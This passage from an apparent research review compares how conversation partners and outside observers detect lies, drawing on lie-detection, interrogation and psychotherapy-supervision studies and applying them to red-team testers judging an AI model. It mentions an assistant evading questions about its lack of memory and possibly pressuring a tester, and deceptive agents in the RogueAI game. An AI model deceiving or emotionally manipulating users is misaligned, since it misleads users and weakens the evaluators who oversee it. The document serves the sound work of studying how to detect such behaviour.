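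The researchers would have to score each kind of fault separately. Suppose a test contained ten contradictions and ten cases of pressure, and the interlocutors caught four contradictions and eight cases of pressure, while the observers caught eight contradictions and four cases of pressure. Each side would score 12 out of 20, so their total scores would show no difference. Yet a pair with one of each would catch at least 16, while two observers who missed the same things would still catch only 12. The researchers would therefore need to test pairs of observers as well as mixed pairs, because any second person might help a little. They would also have to count false alarms, since a judge who calls everything manipulative will catch all 20.

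A further comparison would test whether the interlocutor's feelings provide information that the transcript doesn't. Some observers would receive the interlocutor's notes on how the conversation felt, and others would receive notes of the same length on what was said. If the first group spotted pressure better, the result would support Heimann's use of feelings as an instrument in a way that the questionnaire studies didn't test.

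Parts of this design have precedents in therapy research. Betan and colleagues wished they had used independent observers, perhaps working from audiotapes, and Colli and colleagues suggested using session videos or transcripts. In a University of Massachusetts thesis on countertransference behaviour, therapists and their supervisors both rated the therapist's behaviour. If observers spotted pressure as well as interlocutors do, without any notes on feelings, the main remaining reason to consult the interlocutor's judgment would be to learn what she had meant to do, and a written plan covers much of that.

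## Conversation partners and onlookers in lie-detection experiments

Psychologists have run simpler experiments of this kind with human liars. One person lies or tells the truth in a conversation, and the researchers compare the partner's verdict with that of someone who only watched. They have mostly measured how often each judge was right, not what each one noticed. The results therefore help show whether taking part makes a person easier to fool, but not whether the two judges catch different lies.

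Buller, Strzyzewski and Hunsaker (1991), in *Interpersonal deception*, recorded interviewers questioning people who either lied or told the truth. Fifty observers then each watched two of the interviews on video. The interviewers believed the interviewees more than the observers did, and were worse at detecting deception. Among interviewers and observers who didn't know that the experiment concerned deception, the observers used more accurate cues. Among those who knew, both groups used misleading cues, with the interviewers relying on faces and the observers on voices. Red teamers know that the model may deceive them, so they are closer to the informed groups, though they have no face or voice to judge in a typed conversation.

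Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon (2003), in *The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit*, also found that participants rated the people they talked to more favourably than observers did and were less accurate at detecting deception. The researchers considered this strong support for interpersonal deception theory, which predicts that conversation favours the deceiver.

The conversations probably came from an experiment that Burgoon and colleagues had published two years earlier, since they mention that the same three researchers had used it to compare participants with observers. Burgoon and colleagues themselves compared dialogue, in which both people talked, with monologue, in which one person talked and the other had to listen without replying. The listener in a monologue still sat with the speaker and expected to speak next, so this comparison shows the effect of conversing,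 not of watching from outside.

The researchers recruited 64 students, half of whom brought a friend, and matched the rest with strangers. In each pair, one person answered questions from a set of cards, such as what mistake they had made recently. A coloured number on a card was a secret signal to lie, dodge the question or leave something out. The listeners did not know about the signal and thought their main job was to keep the conversation flowing. Afterwards they rated the truthfulness of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers measured how far each rating was from the speaker's own.

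Listeners were least accurate in dialogues that the speaker began with deceptive answers. But the statistical evidence that dialogue affected accuracy was weak, with p-values of 0.077 and 0.093, both above the usual 0.05 cutoff. Speakers in dialogue also seem to have deceived less thoroughly, which may have hidden part of the effect.

A bigger problem is that the accuracy measure can't separate poor lie detection from a tendency to believe people. Averaged over the session, listeners were off by about 2.0 points on truthful answers and 5.2 points on deceptive ones. Speakers had rated their own truthful answers 9.62 on average and their deceptive ones 2.35, so a listener who wrote down 7.6 every time would have been off by about 2.0 and 5.3 points.

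### The experiments taken together

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 short statements by strangers. Judges classified 54 percent of statements correctly, when guessing would have given 50 percent. They recognised 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies, because they called statements true too often, a tendency known as truth bias.

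Eleven of the experiments directly compared conversation partners with onlookers. For each group, Bond and DePaulo measured how much more truthful the truths seemed than the lies, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). This gap, d, was 0.286 for partners and 0.209 for onlookers. Partners did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about 0.01 in favour of onlookers to 0.18 in favour of partners, so any general advantage for onlookers is probably very small. However, the method assumes that all the experiments measured the same underlying effect, and allowing for real differences between them would widen the interval. Bond and DePaulo searched for studies up to August 2005, so they could have included both experiments that favoured onlookers. If they did, other experiments in the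 set must have favoured partners.

The evidence for leniency was much clearer. In five experiments that measured it, partners judged the speakers more truthful than onlookers did by 0.26 standard deviations, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Taking part didn't make partners measurably worse at telling lies from truths.

Bond and DePaulo also compared results across the whole literature, where most studies used only one kind of judge. Conversation partners called 65.3 percent of statements true and got 52.3 percent right. Third parties who watched someone else's conversation called 55.5 percent true and got 54.1 percent right. The difference in accuracy may not be due to the judge's role, because the studies differed in other ways too and the partners may have faced harder lies. After adjustment for factors such as the speaker's motivation and preparation, accuracy was 52.8 percent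 for partners and 54.0 percent for third parties, a difference of about one statement in a hundred. The controlled experiments deserve more weight because the researchers deliberately varied who the judge was.

Bond and DePaulo explain the leniency differently from Burgoon and colleagues. They think people hesitate to call a partner's statement a lie because doing so means calling the partner a liar, which is a serious accusation. On this view, someone could see the signs of a lie clearly and still give the speaker the benefit of the doubt.

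### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing uncertain yes-or-no judgments, gives a way to separate what a judge can see from what the judge is willing to say. Let H be the share of lies that a judge calls lies, and F the share of truths that the judge wrongly calls lies. Then discrimination (d′, a different quantity from Bond and DePaulo's d) and threshold (c) are:

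d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Suppose every statement arouses some suspicion in the judge, and lies arouse slightly more on average than truths do. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so a judge with a d′ of 0 can't tell lies from truths. The threshold (c) is the level of suspicion at which the judge starts saying "lie", measured from the midpoint between the averages. The judge leans towards belief if c is positive and disbelief if it is negative.

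For example, H and F can be calculated from Bond and DePaulo's averages across studies. If half the statements are lies, the share of statements called true is 1 − (H + F)/2, and the share judged correctly is ½ + (H − F)/2. Partners called 65.3% of statements true and judged 52.3% correctly, so H + F = 2 × (1 − 0.653) = 0.694 and H − F = 2 × 0.523 − 1 = 0.046. This gives H = 0.37 and F = 0.32. The same steps give the figures for onlookers.

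| | Conversation partners | Onlookers |
|---|---|---|
| Statements called true | 65.3% | 55.5% |
| Statements judged correctly | 52.3% | 54.1% |
| Lies caught (H) | 37% | 49% |
| Truths wrongly doubted (F) | 32% | 40% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.39 | 0.14 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the averages come from partly different samples. Bond and DePaulo had 13 samples for the share of statements that partners called true and 18 for partners' accuracy.

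Onlookers caught 49 percent of lies and partners caught 37 percent, but most of that difference comes from the onlookers' greater suspicion. A red team that counted only the lies caught would therefore overestimate how much better onlookers are at telling lies from truths. If the partners kept their own discrimination of 0.12 but adopted the onlookers' threshold of 0.14, they would catch 47 percent of lies and doubt 42 percent of truths. The lower threshold would account for about ten of the twelve percentage points between the groups, and better discrimination for only about two.

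This matters for Ruth and Tomas because a team can change their reporting thresholds without changing their roles. For example, it could tell Ruth to report anything that seems even slightly off.

Accuracy also depends on how often the speaker lies. In 343 of Bond and DePaulo's 384 groups of judges, exactly half the statements were lies. Because this even split is so common, *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, examines its implications. If only ten statements in a hundred were lies, the partners in the example would judge about 65 correctly and the onlookers 58, because trusting speakers is usually right when most are honest. If ninety in a hundred were lies, the partners would get 40 right and the onlookers 50, with no change in either group's ability.

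An assistant that mostly tells the truth would be closer to the ten-in-a-hundred case, where the onlookers would doubt about 41 statements and only five of those would be lies. A team could accept that if checking a doubtful answer takes a minute, but it shouldn't count each doubt as a finding.

### Judges who aren't asking the question

A threshold applies when someone is considering whether a statement is true. According to truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, people usually believe what they hear without considering whether it is true, until something makes them suspicious. In *The Brunswik Lens Model*'s account of the theory, a strong enough trigger makes the listener temporarily suspend belief and examine the message. If the evidence of deception doesn't reach the listener's threshold, the listener goes back to believing the speaker.

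Ruth's notes follow this pattern fairly closely. She wrote "evasive" in response to the second dodge, but by the end of the session she again believed that the assistant meant well.

Levine (2021) argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that accuracy in this default state depends on whether the message is true. Someone who believes every message will judge all the honest ones correctly and all the lies incorrectly. In the laboratory, however, researchers ask judges for a verdict each time. Bond and DePaulo therefore suspect that the judges' average of about 56 percent "true" verdicts understates how much people believe one another in daily life. It might also understate how much a tester believes what she is told while playing Martin, if nobody asks her about honesty until she fills in the form.

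Expecting lies may make a partner less lenient. In *The Electrocortical Signature of Successful and Unsuccessful Deception*, participants acting as detectives judged informants face to face, knowing that some of their statements would be false. They correctly classified 59 percent of truths and 53 percent of lies. With equal numbers of each, that means they called 53 percent of statements true, compared with 65 percent for partners in Bond and DePaulo's data. This is one experiment with an unusual task, but red teamers also expect to be misled, so they may be less lenient than partners in other experiments.

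### Exposure, transcripts and professional experience

An interlocutor who has spent an hour with a model has had time to learn how it normally talks. Bond and DePaulo found some benefit from such exposure. In 21 experimental comparisons, judges who had seen or heard the speaker beforehand were right 55.9 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent for judges who had not. Across studies, though, judges with prior exposure were also more inclined to believe the speaker, calling 62 percent of statements true after adjustment, compared with 55 percent for judges without it.

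An observer can learn the assistant's normal style without taking part in the conversation. If Tomas reads the whole session, he sees as much of that style as Ruth does. If the team sends him only the ten minutes it finds suspicious, he sees less of it, though he might make up some of the difference by reading the assistant's conversations with other people.

People seem to detect lies nearly as well when they read a transcript as when they listen. Transcript readers told lies from truths better than people who watched video without sound, by 0.28 standard deviations across ten comparisons, and did not differ significantly from people who heard the speaker or watched with sound. In five comparisons, however, readers judged messages less truthful than people who watched with sound did, by 0.32 standard deviations. Their judgments of truthfulness did not differ significantly from those of people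 who only heard the speaker, which is the closer comparison for a model that has a voice but no face.

Bond and DePaulo suggest that silent video encourages people to rely on a stereotype of liars as nervous and ashamed, whereas words give them something to think about. The stereotype is unreliable because an honest person who fears being disbelieved can also look nervous.

In 20 comparisons, police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other presumed experts were no better than other people at judging the same messages. The non-experts did better by a negligible 0.025 standard deviations. Across the literature, experts called somewhat fewer statements true, but they were no more accurate after adjustment. Retired detectives hired to read a company's logs would probably be more suspicious than other readers but no better at telling lies from truth.

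### Interrogators who choose their own questions

These results may be unfair to professionals, because detectives don't usually watch a stranger talk for a minute and then guess. In earlier comparisons of active and passive judges, the active ones had to follow a script. *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005) describes an experiment without this restriction. Thirty Swedish police officers, with an average of almost 22 years' experience, each interrogated a student who might have taken part in a staged sale of fake drugs. The officers had a case file and a map, and could ask whatever they liked. Each officer also watched a recording of a colleague's interrogation.

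The officers judged 17 out of 30 cases correctly (56.7 percent) in each role, which is not reliably better than guessing. With so few judgments, the true accuracy in either role could easily have been 40 or 70 percent, so the identical scores don't prove that the roles are equally good. They do suggest that freedom to ask questions does little to help people who don't know which questions to ask. When interrogating, the officers differed widely in the number and type of questions they asked and in how often they interrupted.

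Granhag and Stromwall (2001), in *Deception Detection Based on Repeated Interrogations*, had found something similar with students. Twelve lying and twelve truthful witnesses to a staged event each went through three interrogations over 11 days, and six observers judged each witness from video. Both interrogators and observers were poor at telling liars from truth-tellers, but the interrogators showed a pronounced truth bias.

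Better questioning improved lie detection much more than changing whether the judge took part in the conversation or watched it. In Hartwig's later experiments, students either stole money from a briefcase in a shop or visited the same shop and touched the briefcase for an innocent reason. The interrogator therefore had accurate witness reports and fingerprint evidence about both groups. Interrogators who opened with this evidence allowed guilty suspects to fit a story around it. Those who first asked for an account of the day, and withheld the evidence until the end, gave guilty suspects the chance to deny having been in the shop. Innocent suspects had less reason to hide the visit.

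Among 116 people who watched recordings of these interrogations, those who saw the evidence revealed late got 61.7 percent right, and those who saw it revealed early got 42.9 percent. In another experiment, 82 police trainees did the questioning themselves. Those trained to use the evidence strategically got 85.4 percent right, compared with 56.1 percent for the rest. This training raised accuracy by 29 percentage points, whereas switching between questioning and observing did not improve it in the study of experienced officers.

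Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, report even higher accuracy for skilled questioners. One expert judged all 33 of his interviews correctly, and five others got 97.8 percent right over 89 interviews about cheating. Students who then watched the recordings scored 79.1 percent on the first expert's interviews and 93.6 percent on a sample of the other five's. The questioners did better than the students, but they were also experts, so the gap could reflect experience as well as the difference between asking and watching. The untrained students still did far better than the usual 54 percent when someone else had asked the right questions.

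Medical Xpress (2014) notes that in earlier studies, experts usually just watched videotapes. In the few where they could question people, the researchers either scripted the questions or barred the experts from seeking a confession. An onlooker needs little skill to reach the right verdict when a suspect confesses. Levine, Blair and Clare found in *Diagnostic Utility* that small differences in questioning pushed accuracy above 70 percent in some experiments and below chance in others. A badly chosen question can make an honest person look guilty to everyone who sees the answer.

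The onlooker's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the partner's questions. Tomas may do nearly as well as Ruth if she asks good ones, but if she stops asking, as she did after the assistant said it was hurt, the log may not contain the evidence he needs.

### From spoken lies to typed conversations

Facts usually matter more than behaviour in exposing lies. Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) reports Levine's view that some useful context can raise accuracy to as much as 75 percent. He also cites an experiment in which students reached 69 percent when they watched interviews about issues on their own campus. Bond and DePaulo point out that people describing how they discovered a lie in real life rarely mention how the liar behaved at the time. They tend to say that the discovery took days or longer and involved physical evidence or other people.

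This part of the research probably applies well to red teaming, since Tomas recognised the assistant's dodge only because he knew it had no memory. A team that compares interlocutors with observers should give both the same facts, or it may credit the observers' detachment for results that came from knowing the assistant's specification.

Levine argues that careful thought improves accuracy when the content of a message reveals the lie. This seems to favour Tomas, who has more time to think during the session, but the human experiments don't show that he would still be more accurate than Ruth after she had reread the log.

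Strategic questioning should also work on a model to some extent. Ruth could ask the assistant an open question about what happens after they say goodnight, then ask whether it will remember Martin's daughter's name, and only then mention that it has no memory. If she mentions this first, a misleading assistant can agree. But Hartwig's method works because guilty suspects know what they did and want to hide it. A model might contradict its instructions by mistake, so the contradiction would show that it had said something false, but not that it meant to deceive. A model's confession is also weak evidence, because a model that training has made agreeable might admit to whatever it is accused of.

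The cues to human lying that Buller and colleagues studied mostly disappear in text, but text may have its own. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), people questioned two AI agents in Italian, knowing that one of them could lie. Players picked the deceptive agent in 56.6 percent of 415 completed games. A simple rule based on features of the wording picked it 75.6 percent of the time, because the deceptive agent tended to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers. This suggests that typed deception can leave signs that the questioner misses, though these agents were playing a part in a detective story, and the same signs might not appear in an assistant like Ruth's.

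It is less clear whether partners would be as lenient towards a model as towards a person. If leniency comes from reluctance to call someone a liar, it should shrink when the speaker is a program and the verdict goes on a private form. If it comes from rapport, it could last as long as the exchange feels like a conversation. Ruth accepted the vagueness for a different reason, as she was excusing the assistant for Martin's sake. Lie-detection experiments don't usually give the judge a character to protect, and Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the speakers played imagined people in imagined situations.

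Ruth's session was also far longer than most of what these judges saw. The typical statement in Bond and DePaulo's collection lasted 52 seconds. Granhag and Stromwall's three interrogations are a closer match, and observers who saw all three before giving a verdict did no better than those who saw only one. Observers who gave one verdict after the first interrogation and another after the remaining two did improve. Asking Tomas for a judgment after each half hour may therefore help more than giving him the whole evening to read and asking once, and the same could be true of Ruth.

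## What research on supervision and reflecting teams shows

In a lie-detection experiment, the researchers know who lied and can mark each judge right or wrong. Nobody appears to have tested family therapy's one-way mirror in a similar way, for example by staging a session in which the client hides something and counting how many therapists and how many observers notice. Researchers have mostly studied whether supervised therapists become more skilful, whether clients are satisfied and whether symptoms improve. Any of these could change without an observer noticing something the therapist had missed.

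One table in the systematic review *Empirical research in clinical supervision* covers 19 publications. The main outcomes include how closely therapists followed a treatment method, how depressed their patients were and how much trainees liked their supervision. No entry mentions whether a supervisor spotted anything the therapist had overlooked.

Two trials in that table did give supervisors extra information. In Grossl's 2014 trial of 138 patients, both the trainee and the supervisor received feedback on the patient's progress. The trainees were more satisfied with their supervision, but their patients did not do significantly better than patients whose therapists had the usual supervision. In Davidson's 2017 trial, some trainees and their supervisors also received an alert when a patient was getting worse. Patients in the comparison group, where only the trainee got feedback and nobody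 got alerts, ended up less distressed. However, those patients also had more sessions, and many patients and therapists dropped out of the trial. The alerts may therefore have done no harm, but warning a second person evidently doesn't guarantee a better result.

### Live and delayed supervision

Most writing about live supervision is favourable, but few trials have tested it. Maaß and colleagues found 138 publications on the subject, most of them from family therapy. Of the 138, 87 percent were favourable and 55 percent were not empirical. Only eight were randomised trials, with 339 participants in total.

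In those trials, live supervision beat no supervision in 78 percent of comparisons but beat delayed supervision in only 13 percent. The comparisons covered trainees' skills, patients' outcomes and other variables. Maaß and colleagues conclude that live and delayed supervision are probably about equally effective, and they acknowledge that this fits poorly with the literature's enthusiasm for live supervision.

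However, the trials were too small to settle the matter, averaging about 42 participants. With 21 people in each of two groups, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Live supervision could have a moderate advantage that most of these trials would have missed.

Small trials can also show an advantage by chance. Weck, Jakob and colleagues randomly assigned 23 trainee therapists to receive either prompts on a screen during sessions or feedback on a video afterwards (*The effects of bug-in-the-eye supervision on therapeutic alliance and therapist competence*, 2016). The trainees gave 42 patients 25 sessions of cognitive-behavioural therapy. Two raters who didn't know which supervision each trainee had received then scored 195 recordings.

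The trainees who got prompts were more competent and had a better working relationship (alliance) with their patients. But both differences disappeared when the researchers controlled for scores in the first session. With only 23 people, the better therapists may have ended up in the group with prompts by chance. If supervisors were already sending prompts in the first session, though, the adjustment may also have removed part of a real effect. Patients' outcomes did not differ between the groups.

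Even a clear gain in competence wouldn't have shown that the supervisors noticed more than the therapists did, because a supervisor can raise a trainee's score by reminding them about technique without noticing anything new about the client.

Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, reviewed 32 studies of supervision in general and pooled the results of 13. They separately analysed trials that compared supervision with a passive control, such as no supervision, and trials that compared it with another kind of supervision. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

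| Outcome | Supervision compared with a passive control | Supervision compared with another kind of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist's competence | 0.95 (0.14 to 1.76) | 0.12 (−0.54 to 0.78) |
| Alliance with the patient | 1.12 (0.21 to 2.03) | 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.85) |

The trials in the right-hand column often compared techniques, such as on-screen prompts and video feedback, so they are evidence about when and how an observer should give feedback. Those in the left-hand column are evidence about whether to have a supervisor at all. Each figure comes from only three or four comparisons, and the difference between the columns was not statistically significant for either outcome. Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of all this evidence as very low.

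The effect on patients' symptoms was smaller, at 0.24 standard deviations in favour of supervision, with an interval that just reached zero. The figures for the two kinds of comparison differ between the paper's text and its table, so it is unclear how much the choice of control group affected this result.

The amount of supervision may matter more than its format. When Schreyer and colleagues left out three trials with fewer than three supervision sessions, the overall effect on competence rose from 0.47 to 0.74 standard deviations and became statistically significant. But at least two of those trials had compared one kind of supervision with another, which is a harder test. The rise might therefore have come mostly from dropping harder tests rather than from the number of sessions.

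Giving the supervisor more evidence doesn't always help either. In a trial by Monson and colleagues, some therapists discussed their cases with a consultant and also played audio from their sessions. Their patients did about as well, measured by symptoms, as patients whose therapists had no consultation. The researchers suspected that listening to the audio had used up the time for discussion. A red team would have the same problem if Ruth and Tomas spent their whole meeting rereading a two-hour log.

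Reviewers disagree about what a 2012 trial by Smith and colleagues found. The trial used people trained to play patients to teach motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons for changing. *Empirical research in clinical supervision* lists live telephone supervision as better for overall skill than feedback based on audiotapes, but Schreyer and colleagues report no difference between the two.

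Two older studies came closer to measuring what an observer adds to a judgment. *Clinical supervision of the initial interview* (1979) compared the charts of 78 patients whose first interview with a psychiatry resident was directly supervised with those of 78 patients whose resident had traditional supervision. More than twice as many patients in the first group were still in treatment after four months or had successfully finished a short treatment. The first group's diagnoses were also less pathological.

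So the supervisor's involvement was associated with a different diagnosis. But the researchers selected charts at random rather than assigning patients at random, so healthier patients may have been more likely to get direct supervision. Nobody established which diagnoses were right. A second person who makes diagnoses milder might be correcting the first person's harshness or overlooking an illness.

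In *Videotape recording of dynamic psychotherapy* (1978), half the residents at a large clinic taped one session and took the tape to their next supervision meeting. The residents found taping stressful and liked it less afterwards. The paper reports that supervisors got some diagnostic benefit from the tapes, but not whether the residents already knew what the supervisors learned.

### Gaps in therapists' accounts

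Recordings can reveal omissions that trainees wouldn't report in a survey. *The fate of the clinical interview* (1981) compared videotapes of 26 interviews by medical students with what the students told their supervisors. The students left out 54 percent of the themes on the tapes and distorted 37 themes, or 6 percent, across 14 of the interviews.

If 37 themes were 6 percent of the total, there were about 600, or more than 20 in each interview. Nobody could report all of them in a short meeting, and a student may have noticed a theme but judged it unimportant. The study therefore measured what students left out of their accounts, which may be much more than they failed to notice.

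Trainees also have reasons to leave things out on purpose. An article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy mentions that they want approval, fear that a supervisor will judge them inadequate, and need glowing letters of recommendation. A tester whose manager reads her notes might similarly hesitate to write that she felt bad and apologised to a chatbot.

Therapists can nevertheless report some of their own actions quite well. In *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy*, Marino, Porter and colleagues (2026) used 165 recordings made by 18 therapists at a New York clinic between 2007 and 2012. Right after each session, the therapist rated how thoroughly and how often they had used seven family therapy techniques. Two trained observers later rated the same session from the recording.

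The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. Agreement between therapists and observers was 0.76 for the seven techniques combined. It was good, at 0.72, on whether the therapist had worked on parents' monitoring and family rules, but only 0.31 on whether the therapist had explored underlying themes such as trust or loyalty. The observers agreed with each other at 0.63 or better on every technique, so careless observation can't fully explain the disagreement about themes.

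If testers are similar, Ruth's statement that Martin asked three times about memory will be more reliable than her statement that she explored the assistant's honesty. The first statement is also easy to check against the log.

Marino and colleagues found that therapists overestimated their use of the techniques in sessions with one person and were more accurate when several family members were present. They had expected the opposite, because a full room might give an exaggerated impression of how much family work was going on. They don't explain the difference. Besides distance, the observers had the advantage of two months of training, whereas the therapists had a three-hour session on the techniques and the scoring.

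### Reflecting teams and co-therapy

Reflecting teams have even less evidence behind them. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health (2023), in *Co-therapy and reflecting teams in couples and family therapy*, searched for studies comparing a single therapist with a reflecting team or with two co-therapists treating a couple or family together. It found no studies that measured effects. The reviewers excluded papers whose title and abstract didn't mention a second therapist, so they may have missed some. Green and Herget's small trial comes fairly close to such a comparison, but it tested a single consultation with a Milan-style team.

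The institute found eight qualitative studies of people's experiences with reflecting teams. Many clients valued positive comments, clear language and concrete advice. Some felt uncomfortable and self-conscious, and some missed having anyone on the team who shared their gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The institute had low confidence in these findings, partly because of weaknesses in the studies' methods.

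The Norwegian review rated its confidence in the findings of five co-therapy studies as moderate, and only one of those studies covered clients' own experiences. Several therapists said that a second therapist made it easier to stay focused and keep an overview in complicated cases, such as families with many children. This is the closest the review comes to claiming that two people notice more than one, but it is the therapists' belief, and nobody checked whether pairs missed less than therapists working alone.

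The therapists also said co-therapy suffers when the partners hold very different professional views, have unequal experience, communicate poorly, or compete to be the most competent therapist in the room. Ruth and Tomas could compete in the same way if the company rewarded whichever of them found more faults.

*The effects of meeting a family therapy supervision team on client satisfaction* (2010) describes a randomised trial in which 86 clients either met the supervision team behind the mirror or did not. Satisfaction after the first session did not differ significantly between the two groups, though it tended to be higher among clients who hadn't met the team. This is mildly reassuring for clinics that keep observers out of sight, but it matters little to a red team, which has no client to satisfy.

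### Countertransference seen by therapists and supervisors

Studies of countertransference come closer to Ruth and Tomas, because some of them asked a participant and an observer to rate the same session.

In Dadlani (2010), *Countertransference Behavior and Alliance Quality as a Function of Therapist Self-Insight*, eight trainee therapists each treated one patient. After the fifth, sixth and seventh sessions, the trainee filled in a 21-item questionnaire about their own behaviour. A supervisor watched the full recording and filled in the same questionnaire, usually before the two met to discuss the session. None of them knew the purpose of the research.

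The questionnaire covers negative and positive countertransference. The negative kind includes criticising the patient and frequently changing the topic. The positive kind looks supportive but goes too far, as when a therapist befriends the patient or offers too much reassurance. Martin's apology to the assistant would count as the positive kind if Ruth had him make it because she felt bad.

Dadlani expected supervisors to report more countertransference than the trainees, especially positive countertransference, because people may not notice when they are getting drawn into a relationship. Instead, supervisors reported 0.56 standard deviations less overall, and the gap was widest for positive countertransference, at 0.77. With only eight trainees, both intervals include zero, so there may be no real difference.

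Dadlani suggests that a therapist can sense a small departure from how they usually behave with a particular patient, whereas a supervisor compares what they see with the therapist's general behavior. Tomas faced a version of this problem when he couldn't tell whether Martin's apology was a tactic. Supervisors may also have made allowances for beginners, or been reluctant to see failings in people they had trained. A red-team observer who isn't the tester's teacher would have less reason for either.

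A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, however. Trainees who practised mainly cognitive-behavioural therapy said they found the questionnaire difficult and might have reported countertransference where there was none. In signal detection terms, the trainees may have had a lower threshold for reporting countertransference than their supervisors, better discrimination, or both. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it has no independent record of what was countertransference. Dadlani recommends adding independent observers, who have less at stake in how well the therapist appears to do.

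A larger study gives more support for using outside observers. Dadlani describes how Ligiéro and Gelso (2002) had 50 trainees and their supervisors rate each trainee's alliance with one patient. The supervisors also rated the trainee's countertransference. When supervisors saw more negative countertransference, both they and the trainees rated the alliance as weaker. Only the supervisors rated the emotional bond with the patient as weaker when they saw more positive countertransference. Trainees and supervisors disagreed most about the alliance when the trainee showed the most countertransference.

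This fits the idea that excessive warmth is harder than irritation for the person feeling it to recognise. If so, Ruth is more likely to notice that an assistant has annoyed her than that it has charmed her. But the same supervisors rated both the behaviour and the bond, so one who disapproved of a trainee's friendliness might have marked down both. The patients' own ratings would have been a useful check.

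According to Dadlani, Hayes, Riker and Ingram (1997) studied 20 cases in which supervisors observed how much the therapist avoided the patient or the patient's concerns. In the eight unsuccessful cases, the more the therapist avoided these, the lower patients, therapists and supervisors rated the treatment. They found no relationship in the 12 successful cases. An observer's rating can therefore be related to something that patients also notice, but eight cases are very little evidence.

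Rocco and Filipponi (2021), in *The relationship between self-observed and other-observed countertransference and session outcome*, analysed 69 sessions by 23 trainees. The trainees rated their own reactions, and three outside observers rated the trainees' behaviour. The two sets of ratings correlated, but on different dimensions, and they related differently to session outcome. Some of the mismatch arose because the trainees and observers used different questionnaires. Rocco and Filipponi still recommend collecting both kinds of ratings, since one can't replace the other.

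### Ruptures, and a change of seats

In most of these comparisons Ruth corresponds to the therapist, because she is the professional at work. But as Martin she receives help from the assistant, which puts her closer to the patient's position and raises the question of what patients notice about their therapists that outsiders don't.

Researchers have studied this by looking at ruptures, moments of tension or breakdown in the collaboration between patient and therapist. The most relevant study in *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*, a 2011 review by Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, covered 151 sessions with five patients. The patients reported ruptures in 42 percent of the sessions. Judges who read the transcripts found signs of ruptures in 77 percent, and their findings were not significantly associated with the patients' reports.

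If the judges' ratings were unrelated to the patients' reports, the judges would have flagged 77 percent of the sessions in which the patient reported a rupture and 77 percent of the others. Measured against the patients' reports, they would have had a low threshold for flagging ruptures and no ability to tell which sessions had them. One could equally treat the judges as right and conclude that the patients missed many ruptures. Safran and colleagues worry that patients underreport ruptures because they are unaware of them or uncomfortable admitting them. A patient can also feel hurt without saying anything that shows it in a transcript.

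Coutinho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing two methods of identifying alliance rupture events*, found something similar with video. Six trained judges watched 201 sessions from 38 pairs of patients and therapists and detected more ruptures than the patients' questionnaires showed. For this reason, Coutinho and colleagues call observation crucial. But they had expected the observers to detect more, and the higher count is an advantage only if the extra ruptures were real.

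Taking part in a conversation doesn't always make people notice less. Safran and colleagues cite a study of 30 patients in which therapists reported ruptures in 43 percent of sessions and patients in 19 percent. In another study, 56 percent of therapists and 37 percent of patients reported at least one rupture in the first six sessions. Both groups took part, so the therapists' training or their responsibility for the session may have made them more alert. These studies compare patients with therapists or outside judges, but not trained participants with trained outsiders, which is the comparison a red team most needs.

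Participants' reports of ruptures predict some outcomes of therapy. In one of the studies that Safran and colleagues review, when patients and therapists together reported more intense ruptures, the patient's relationships with other people improved less (a correlation of −0.35). Patients also tended to stay in treatment when they and their therapists had repaired the ruptures. The ruptures that participants noticed were therefore worth recording, even if an outsider would not have considered them ruptures.

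Safran and colleagues also give an example in which the therapist's own feelings provided the clue. Liz, a 26-year-old patient, seemed to be talking about important matters, and treatment appeared to be going well. Her therapist noticed that he felt pressure to keep asking her concrete questions so the conversation would run smoothly. When he told her this, it emerged that she was trying to work out what he wanted so as not to disappoint him, as she did with domineering men. Someone reading the transcript might have seen only a cooperative patient and an attentive therapist. The example is condensed, however, and was chosen because the method worked.

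### How well therapists judge themselves

People who distrust participants' judgments often point out that therapists rate their own work highly. In *An investigation of self assessment bias*, 25 percent of mental health professionals placed their skill at the 90th percentile of their profession, and none placed themselves below average. Compared with published figures, the professionals overestimated how many of their clients improved and underestimated how many got worse.

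Probst, Humer and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes of psychotherapists towards their own performance*, asked 229 Austrian psychotherapists to rate their own performance from 0 (poorest) to 100 (best). Their ratings averaged 79 when they compared themselves with all psychotherapists, and almost 78 when they compared themselves with colleagues who used the same approach.

A tester who rated herself like this might be too confident that no assistant could manipulate her. But these surveys measured therapists' confidence in their general ability, and an overconfident therapist might still notice what happened in a particular session. The surveys also don't show that observers are more modest. Most supervisors are therapists too, and Tomas may think just as highly of his skill at reading transcripts.

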